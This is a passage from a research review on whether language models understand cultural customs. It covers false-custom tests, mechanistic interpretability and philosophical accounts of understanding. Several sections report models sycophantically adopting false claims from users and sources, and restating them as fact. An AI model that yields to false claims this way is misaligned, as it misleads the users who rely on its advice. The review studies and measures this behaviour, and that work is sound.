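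For the birthday scene, these results show whether a model lacks the custom or something overrides it. If the model advises the host to wait when the prompt mentions only "Indonesia", but to open the present after the false claim, the claim has overridden the custom. The taboo study by He and colleagues could not distinguish an override from a failure to retrieve the taboo, because its requests contained no competing claim that researchers could block.

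Blocking the country's name instead of the false custom lowered resistance by only 2 to 4 points. So the name has little influence on the answer once a false claim is present, although it clearly improves a model's advice when nothing contradicts it.

### Guides, hearsay and doubt

Arif and colleagues kept the wording of each false custom the same and changed only how the prompt presented it. The table shows how often the models resisted.

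| Presentation of the false custom | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Plain statement | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Plain statement, but ahead of the country's name | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen's jump from 48% to 86% fits the idea that it treats a plain statement as a rule of the exercise and a rumour as something it can dispute. But a guide also makes claims about the real world, and Qwen accepted nearly all of them. So models that take customs from retrieved documents would be especially easy to mislead.

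Arif and colleagues conclude that models accept a custom because of how the prompt presents it, not because it is true. Because the experiment used only false customs, it gives better evidence that presentation matters than that truth does not. When the user expressed doubt, Qwen gave the right advice 91% of the time, compared with roughly 75% when the prompt gave only the country. Some of that improvement may come from reversing the claim. If a user doubts that Indonesians open presents immediately, a model can answer that they wait without using any knowledge of Indonesia. Adding the same doubt to true customs would show whether Qwen distinguishes true customs from false ones or rejects whatever the user doubts.

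The models yielded less often on customs they had learned. On the full question set, Llama resisted 26% of the false claims when it had given the right advice from the country alone, and 6.5% when it hadn't. This difference could arise even if the model never checks the claim against what it has learned. If a false claim sometimes fails to influence the answer, the model gives the advice it would have given anyway, which is right only when it has learned the custom. Of 15 sampled Llama answers that resisted, 14 never mentioned the false claim, which fits this explanation. Qwen explicitly corrected or questioned the claim in 12 of 15, which looks much more like checking.

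### Similar knowledge, opposite reactions

To find out whether teaching the models more customs would help, Arif and colleagues trained them on example answers about 67 countries and kept eight others, including Indonesia, for testing. One version of each model learned only from prompts that named the country. Another also learned from prompts with values, true customs and false customs, with example answers that corrected the false ones. For Llama, they trained a further version that also learned to follow personal requests, such as a host in Japan asking a guest to keep their shoes on. These are Llama's results, with the first three rows covering countries from the training set:

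| Share of suitable advice | Untrained | Country answers | With corrections | With corrections and requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 58.6% | 70.4% | 70.1% | 70.6% |
| Country and true custom | 93.3% | 99.6% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
| Country and false custom | 17.3% | 5.7% | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| True custom, no country | 77.0% | 98.2% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| False custom, no country | 28.3% | 10.5% | 80.4% | 66.6% |
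| Personal request | 74.9% | 71.9% | 25.6% | 100.0% |

Training on country answers improved Llama's advice by 12 points when the prompt named only the country, but made it even less likely to reject a false custom. Gemma's resistance to false customs fell from 17% to 4% after this training, and Qwen's fell from 41% to 15%. One possible reason is that the example answers state an expectation and then apply it to the scene, and a false custom in the prompt supplies such an expectation. Other kinds of training can have similar side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that when users stated false beliefs, models trained to be warmer had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the originals.

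Both trained versions of Llama gave the right advice about 70% of the time when given only the country, but their resistance to false customs differed by 80 percentage points. The amount they had learned about customs can't explain that difference. This is the clearest evidence in the literature that a model can encode a fact without using it to check claims. The corrections worked just as well for the eight countries left out of the training, and they raised resistance to 88% in Gemma and 92% in Qwen.

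It is much less clear that the version trained on corrections checks claims against what it has learned about the country. When the prompt named no country, the model had no particular country to check against, yet it gave the documented advice 80% of the time, whether the claim was true or false. Naming the country added only 5 to 7 percentage points.

The false claims even seem to have helped this version. It gave the right advice for 70% of records when the prompt named only the country, and for 85% when the prompt also contained a false custom. A false claim about Indonesia reveals the Indonesian custom only if the model works out that the claim is false and reverses it. The model may have learned to recognise the sort of sentence DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes as a contradiction, or to prefer the sort of custom the Cultural Atlas describes, and either would carry over to new countries.

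The conflict signal is evidence that the training did more than teach the models to judge wording. In the untrained Llama, the signal separated false customs from true ones with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Training on country answers raised the score only to 0.73, while adding corrections to the training raised it to 0.95. Gemma's score rose from 0.67 to 0.94 and Qwen's from 0.85 to 0.98. The signal depends on the combination of custom and country, so a model that judged only the wording would be less likely to show it. However, the trained models begin their answers by correcting a false custom, and the researchers measured the signal just before the answer starts, so it may partly reflect the correction the model is about to write.

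A better control would use the same sentence for two countries. "Gifts are opened immediately" contradicts the documented custom in Indonesia but would be true somewhere else. A model that only recognises suspicious sentences would treat the two cases alike, while one whose response depends on the country would reject the claim only for Indonesia.

Llama's willingness to follow personal requests fell from 75% to 26%, which also suggests that the corrections taught it something cruder than checking. A host's request that a guest keep their shoes on isn't false just because the general custom is to take them off. Adding examples of personal requests fixed this completely, but the requests all had a similar form, and resistance to false customs stated without a country fell from 80% to 67%.

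### When a model should believe the user

A user who describes a custom may live in the country, and customs differ between regions and families. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that we should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. They use Bayes' rule as an ideal standard. For the gift custom, if a source is right with probability $r$, the rule is

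$$\frac{p(\text{wait} \mid \text{claim})}{p(\text{open} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{p(\text{wait})}{p(\text{open})} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident that Indonesians wait to open presents. If a user who is right 80% of the time says they open them immediately, the model's confidence in waiting should fall to about 69%, and it should still advise waiting. If instead a guide that is right 95% of the time says this, the model's confidence should fall to about 32%, so accepting the false custom would be a reasonable mistake.

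This justifies part of what the models did, especially relying more on a guide than on a rumour. But a model that weighed its own knowledge should give up a right answer much less often than a wrong one. With the country named, Llama adopted a true custom in 85% of cases where its own advice had been wrong, and a false custom in 74% of cases where its advice had been right. Gemma's figures were similar, at 85% and 77%. Qwen's were 85% and 49%, so it distinguished true customs from false ones far better.

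A model can trust a user without repeating the claim as a fact about a whole country. For example, its answer could be that people in Indonesia usually wait but that the user's hosts may do things differently. Arif and colleagues found that Llama restated the false custom as fact in 75% of answers, Gemma in 85% and Qwen in 58%. Of the answers whose advice didn't match the true custom, only 5% to 14% expressed doubt about the false one.

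The true customs all come from the Cultural Atlas, which could be wrong or out of date. The human checks did not test its accuracy, as was also the case with NormAd. According to one judge, for 48% of the customs none of the three models resisted the false version, and some of those "false" versions may well be acceptable in practice.

Mistakes in the Atlas would make the models appear to accept false customs more often than they do. These mistakes matter less when a comparison uses the same customs throughout, such as between a guide and a rumour as the source, or between two trained versions of Llama. But correction training also teaches a model to stick to the Atlas, so the model could reject a user's correct description of her own family in Bandung.

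### Models also yield on films and science

Models also accept false claims unrelated to customs. When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, researchers call it a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from conflicts between texts in the prompt and from contradictions within the model's knowledge.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 facts, such as who directed a film. When the prompt put a false answer before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it 98% of the time. When the models gave their own answer before reading the false one, Claude followed the false answer 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%. In this second version, all five models kept their own answers more often when the subject was well known. Similarly,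 the models in CultureLens resisted false customs more for countries whose customs they had learned better.

The instructions made an even bigger difference. Jeripity Venkata found that models nearly always followed the false statement when told to answer only from the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly found that the effect of a conflict between the text and stored knowledge depends on which one the task calls for. It also found that models asked for stored knowledge rely on it more when the text is implausible.

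The quality of the false text may also explain why earlier studies got different results. In one, models kept their own answers about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the text about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata points out that the first study swapped names in existing passages, so other details still fitted the original answer. The second used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Each false custom in CultureLens is a single sentence, with no surrounding text that could reveal it as false.

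Shapira and colleagues tested models on factual questions from school and university subjects. When a user suggested an answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, even though half of the suggestions were correct, and Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time. Opus 5 was therefore better than Sonnet 5 at ignoring bad claims but much worse at accepting good ones.

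The internal evidence also points to a general mechanism. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B science questions along with a user's wrong opinion. They replaced hidden states at the last token of the prompt with those from the same question without the opinion. The opinion began to affect that token around layer 12, and the model started to retrieve its answer at layer 17. A small group of earlier attention heads carried the opinion, and removing them greatly reduced agreement with wrong opinions while barely affecting accuracy on ordinary questions.

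Llama takes in a false custom in the same layers, 12 to 15. The same heads may be responsible, but nobody has compared them across the two studies. Such heads may not have fixed roles. *Memory vs. Context?* reports earlier findings that heads favouring the prompt and heads favouring stored knowledge can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also switched agreement with a user's wrong opinion on and off by swapping hidden states, but in late layers.

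Shapira and colleagues show why the problem is hard to fix. They set to zero the 1,000 Llama weights that most supported agreement with users' mistakes. Llama then agreed with fewer mistakes and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but it also accepted fewer true corrections from reliable sources. When they chose weights using only reliable sources, about a third matched the first set. Similarly, the corrections to Llama that made it reject false customs also made it follow fewer true ones.

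In CultureLens, the untrained Llama and Gemma fail the checking test, and Qwen passes it only when the prompt presents the claim as doubtful. Given the research above, these results aren't good evidence that the models have only stored separate facts about Indonesia. Models that accept the wrong director for a film would probably accept a false custom however well they understood the culture. CultureLens has no comparison questions about other subjects, and its free-writing prompts don't tell the models to rely on their own knowledge. Adding such questions and that instruction would show whether models check customs less than they check other facts, and how much of their acceptance of false customs comes from treating the prompt as something they should obey.

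## Whether internal evidence can count as understanding at all

Llama often gives the right advice about a custom when a prompt names only the country, then stops giving it when the prompt adds a false claim. Someone who thinks of understanding as an inner state could say that Llama understands the custom but fails to use that understanding. Someone who thinks of understanding as an ability would say that Llama understands the custom only partly or not at all. Both accept the same measurements, so more measurements won't settle the disagreement.

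Another objection is that if culture is something people do and keep changing, a model's orderly representation of 75 countries could consist largely of stereotypes.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the view, drawn from philosophers such as Jonathan Kvanvig, that understanding is a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. On this view, a person who has memorised 500 separate facts about Indonesia understands little until they see how the facts are connected. Beckmann and Queloz look for structures inside models that make such connections, and sort these structures into three tiers.

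Conceptual understanding involves connecting different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that activates for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in pictures, and in phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF". It reaches its highest values only for this bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz consider this result important evidence because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

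State-of-the-world understanding connects things through facts that happen to be true, such as the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. A more demanding example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board. Pieces change colour during play, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Researchers could still use linear probes to read nearly every square from the hidden states, once they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When they edited the hidden states to change a piece, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

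Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Another small model learned to add numbers on a circle of 113, where 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. By then it treated numbers as rotations, and scored each possible answer $c$ to $a + b$ roughly as

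$$\text{score}(c) \;\propto\; \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

with five different values of $k$. Every term reaches its maximum when $c$ is the right answer, and for wrong answers the terms partly cancel. One short formula does the work of a table of 12,769 sums.

### Where the cultural findings fit

The evidence is strongest for the first tier. Khanuja and colleagues found features in Gemma that are active mainly for one country or a group of related ones. England, Scotland, Ireland and the UK, for example, share a feature for British culture. Steering with such features moves responses towards a country, so they have the causal role that Beckmann and Queloz ask for. The Golden Gate feature responds even to descriptions that leave out the bridge's name, but nobody has shown that a cultural feature responds to a Thai custom in a text without names or telltale words.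 Gemma may therefore have a concept of Thailand without a concept of how people there live.

At the second tier, models clearly hold many links between facts. The probes that Chelombitko and colleagues trained could tell from a name such as Perun which tradition a god belongs to. But one such link is enough to reach this tier, so a model can reach it with cultural knowledge alone. Othello-GPT does more, because altering one piece changes which moves are legal elsewhere on the board. A similar test for culture could alter one thing a model holds about Indonesia, such as a concern not to embarrass guests, and check whether its advice on presents, criticism and refusals all changed to match. The neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues found to matter for both facts and etiquette don't show this kind of connection, since the same neurons could store unconnected facts.

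A third-tier principle would connect many customs. For example, concern about embarrassing others might explain both why people in Indonesia wait to open presents and why people in Thailand criticise indirectly. The closest candidates are the individualism and collectivism features in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, but nobody has tested whether they affect a model's advice about customs.

Behavioural tests by Arif and colleagues provide a hint. Adding the value behind a custom to a prompt that already named the country improved the models' advice by 8 to 13 points. In 2,208 of the 3,495 records with a value, the sentence about the value shared no content words with the custom, and the advice still improved by 7 to 11 points. The models can therefore get from a value to a custom without copying words. But the prompt supplied the value, and Arif and colleagues think it only helped the models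 choose among customs they already associated with the country. A harder test would have a model infer the value behind several unfamiliar customs and use it to predict another.

Modular addition may also be the wrong standard for culture, which has no formula. No general principle about China would predict that wearing a green hat implies the wearer's partner is unfaithful. A lifelong resident of Jakarta also relies on many particular cases. Failing to find a compact principle in a model is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't understand a culture, although finding one would be strong evidence that it does.

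Beckmann and Queloz caution that models use a "motley mix" of mechanisms, with memorised answers, rough shortcuts and general rules operating side by side. A model may have a good mechanism and still produce its answer through another. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but models often reject valid arguments because the premises are implausible. Something similar may happen when a false custom displaces advice that a model would otherwise give.

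In one experiment, researchers removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs. The models lost much of their ability to recite texts and answer questions from memory, but largely kept their logical reasoning and could still answer questions about a text in front of them. Researchers could repeat this with cultural questions. If a model could no longer state customs but still gave good advice after reading them, it would be storing customs as separate facts and applying them with general mechanisms.

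### Culture as something people do

Zhou and colleagues object to treating culture as a body of facts. Their argument relies on two terms from the study of language and society. People in the American Midwest tend to call fizzy drinks "pop", while many other Americans call them "soda", so saying "pop" can signal that a speaker is from the Midwest. Linguists call this link between a way of speaking or acting and its social meaning indexicality. People also remark that Midwesterners say "pop". Such remarks are metapragmatic discourse, or talk about how people talk or behave.

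Many cultural datasets are built from statements like "in this group, people widely accept this belief". Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers who collect such statements are mainly collecting stereotypes. They use the word as the linguist William Labov did, for forms that people openly comment on, so a stereotype in this sense can be true. But it reveals more about the people who comment than about the people they describe, and a collection of stereotypes leaves out every custom that nobody thinks worth mentioning.

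A stereotype can also outlast the way of life it came from. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sports, an image that goes back to the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education. If models learn a similarly dated picture of countries, that could help explain Daryani and colleagues' finding that models mostly missed reversals in a country's values.

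The same behaviour can also mean different things in different situations. Zhou and colleagues cite research on Asian American high school students who imitated a foreign accent, which could be mockery between classmates but a way of accommodating immigrant parents. In another example, one Latina student asks another a question in Spanish, and the other tells her not to speak Spanish to her because hers isn't good enough. The two are arguing about who counts as Mexican, which a list of facts about Mexican Americans would not help a reader see. By this standard, a model that can state the Indonesian gift custom understands it only if it can also recognise when a host who opens a present at once is being rude and when the host is being affectionate.

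The objection applies most clearly to the tests. CultureLens and NormAd take their customs from the Cultural Atlas, which explains cultures to outsiders. BLEnD uses answers from residents, but they were still asked to describe what people do.

It applies less clearly to the models, whose training text also includes stories, arguments and forum posts in which people say "pop" without remarking on it. Arif and colleagues may have found a culture that models learned partly in this way. They read 45 answers that the judges had marked as conflicting with the customs of the country in question, which the prompts had not named. All but one of the answers recommended specific behaviour, consistently that of a direct, punctual and egalitarian office. They advised using first names and giving every opinion equal weight regardless of age, and they called a delay of 15 minutes unprofessional. None of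 the prompts had asked for American or British manners. The models may have picked up these habits from etiquette guides or from their training as assistants, but they may also have absorbed them from text that never presents them as a culture.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that many projects should aim for localisation, which means making a particular product work for its users. A recipe app might suggest local substitutes for an ingredient. For a health chatbot, how much its users know about medicine may matter more than their nationality. Developers can test whether either product works for its users without deciding whether the model understands a culture.

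### A map of countries or a map of stereotypes

If Zhou and colleagues are right, a clean internal map of countries may be a map of how people write about them. The maps that Arif and colleagues measured would fit this. Across 2,775 pairs of countries, the distances in Llama correlated at 0.86 with those in Qwen and 0.70 with those in Gemma. Because different companies built the three models, Arif and colleagues suggest that the shared arrangement reflects how training texts describe countries. However, they also gave the models the same scenes for each country, which could explain some of the agreement.

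These maps correlate with the World Values Survey, which records what residents report about their own values. The correlation is 0.51 to 0.54 at each model's best layer, although choosing that layer after seeing the results inflates the figure. The match is some evidence that the maps contain more than outsiders' clichés, but accurate stereotypes would match the survey too. A better test would use countries whose reputation differs from what their residents report, and check which of the two the model's distances match more closely.

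In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) compared models with residents more directly. They used a survey that had asked people in nine countries which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. A language model sorted the answers into 11 categories, such as cuisine, customs and values. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to 85 kinds of request about each country's culture, and sorted the responses in the same way.

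People's answers were concentrated, with architecture and physical spaces making up 45% of the labels on average and customs 14%. The models' answers were spread much more evenly. GPT-4o and Claude matched residents' priorities less well for countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. The three models' errors correlated at about 0.97. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the training text, and compare the models' view of a culture to a tourist's.

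Much of the 0.97 follows from how they calculated it. Each error is a model's share for a category minus the residents' share, so the same residents' share enters every model's error. If two models' shares had nothing to do with each other or with the residents' shares, their errors would still correlate at

$$r = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the spread of the residents' shares and $\sigma_m$ the spread of each model's. The published figures give a $\sigma_h$ of about 13 percentage points. For two models with fairly even shares and a spread of 2 points, the correlation would be 0.98. Within single categories, where the large share for architecture no longer dominates, the average correlation is 0.82, and for events it is only 0.35.

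The evenness may also come partly from the format. One French respondent answered only "the baguette, the beret and snails", while a model asked for a description writes several paragraphs and touches on most categories. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge that people and models answered different questions. They also conclude that models neglect residents' deeper values, but values made up only 7% of the residents' labels, less than the 9% they would get in a description that gave all 11 categories equal space.

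A survey that asks people to describe their culture records how they talk about their practices (metapragmatic discourse), and residents can repeat stereotypes about themselves, as the French answer suggests. The study therefore compares models' descriptions with residents' descriptions. It provides useful evidence that the two differ in emphasis, but it can't show whether models have learned what people do.

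Models may still contain more information about a country than stereotypes. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, steering produced less stereotypical stories than naming the country did, which suggests that the name brings out some of the clichés. But GPT-4o judged the stories and may have learned the same clichés. People from those countries would be better judges.

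### Inner state or ability

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something doesn't consist in having the right statements in mind. If people had to consult a rule before they could act intelligently, consulting that rule intelligently would require another rule, and so on without end. On Ryle's view, a guest who knows how to behave at a party shows it by behaving well at parties.

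Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point about rules in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil learns to keep adding two and does so correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. A formula in his head wouldn't determine the correct continuation, because he could interpret the formula in his own way too. The correct continuation depends on how people use the rule in practice. Similarly, a hidden state that encodes the gift custom can't by itself determine whether the custom covers a leaving present at an office in Bandung. The people there decide that, and they may decide differently in ten years. Wittgenstein's view is close to that of Zhou and colleagues, although Beckmann and Queloz also cite him, for his remark that understanding consists in "seeing connections".

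On the other side, *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) defends the idea that models can have tacit knowledge. Budding builds on the philosopher Martin Davies, who held that a system can know a rule it never states if an inner structure corresponding to the rule causes the behaviour the rule describes. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions, but Budding argues that language models can. One condition, causal systematicity, requires roughly that the same inner cause operates in every case the rule covers. For the gift custom, a single state would have to produce the advice about birthday presents, souvenirs and wedding gifts. Researchers could test this with patching or ablation, but nobody has done so for a custom.

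Behaviour alone can also mislead. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that looks up every reply in an enormous table. Its conversation could be faultless, yet few people would say it understands anything. A defender of the ability view can answer that no real table could cover every conversation, and that understanding is the ability to handle cases nobody prepared for. This answer is fair in principle, but in practice researchers rarely know which cases are new to a model, and a model with potemkin understanding can pass a short exam.

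Even if understanding is an ability, internal evidence can help explain it. Sugar's structure explains why it dissolves, although having that structure isn't the same as dissolving. Similarly, Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board explains how it finds legal moves in games unlike those it trained on. The model seems to rely on this representation less in the last few moves of a game, which suggests where the ability may break down.

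Internal evidence can also rule out memorisation as the source of a model's answers. In the model that learned modular addition, researchers disabled the general rule to measure how well the model performed from memory alone, then disabled everything else to measure how well it performed with the rule alone. They repeated this during training to follow how the rule replaced the memorised sums. Studies of culture in language models have no comparable test.

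### Claims that hold on either view

Some of the findings mean much the same whichever view is right, while others depend on it.

| Claim | If understanding is an inner state | If understanding is an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Models encode which tradition a god's name belongs to, beyond what its spelling reveals | True, and a small part of understanding | True, but not yet understanding |
| A false custom can displace advice that a model would otherwise give | True: the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it | True: the model has the ability only in some conditions |
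| Steering towards a country makes more answers fit that country | True: the state affects behaviour | True: the model can do more than it usually does |
| A model that repeats false customs doesn't understand the culture | Doesn't follow | Follows, at least in part |
| An open model understands a culture | Unproven: nobody has found a structure that connects its customs | Unproven: advice is unreliable even on documented customs |

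Zhou and colleagues could accept the claims about false customs and steering if "custom" means something people have written down about a country, but they would deny that better scores on such customs bring a model steadily closer to understanding the culture. A model could give the documented advice for all 75 countries, and explain the values behind it, without being able to tell whether a host in Bandung who opens a present immediately has offended anyone.
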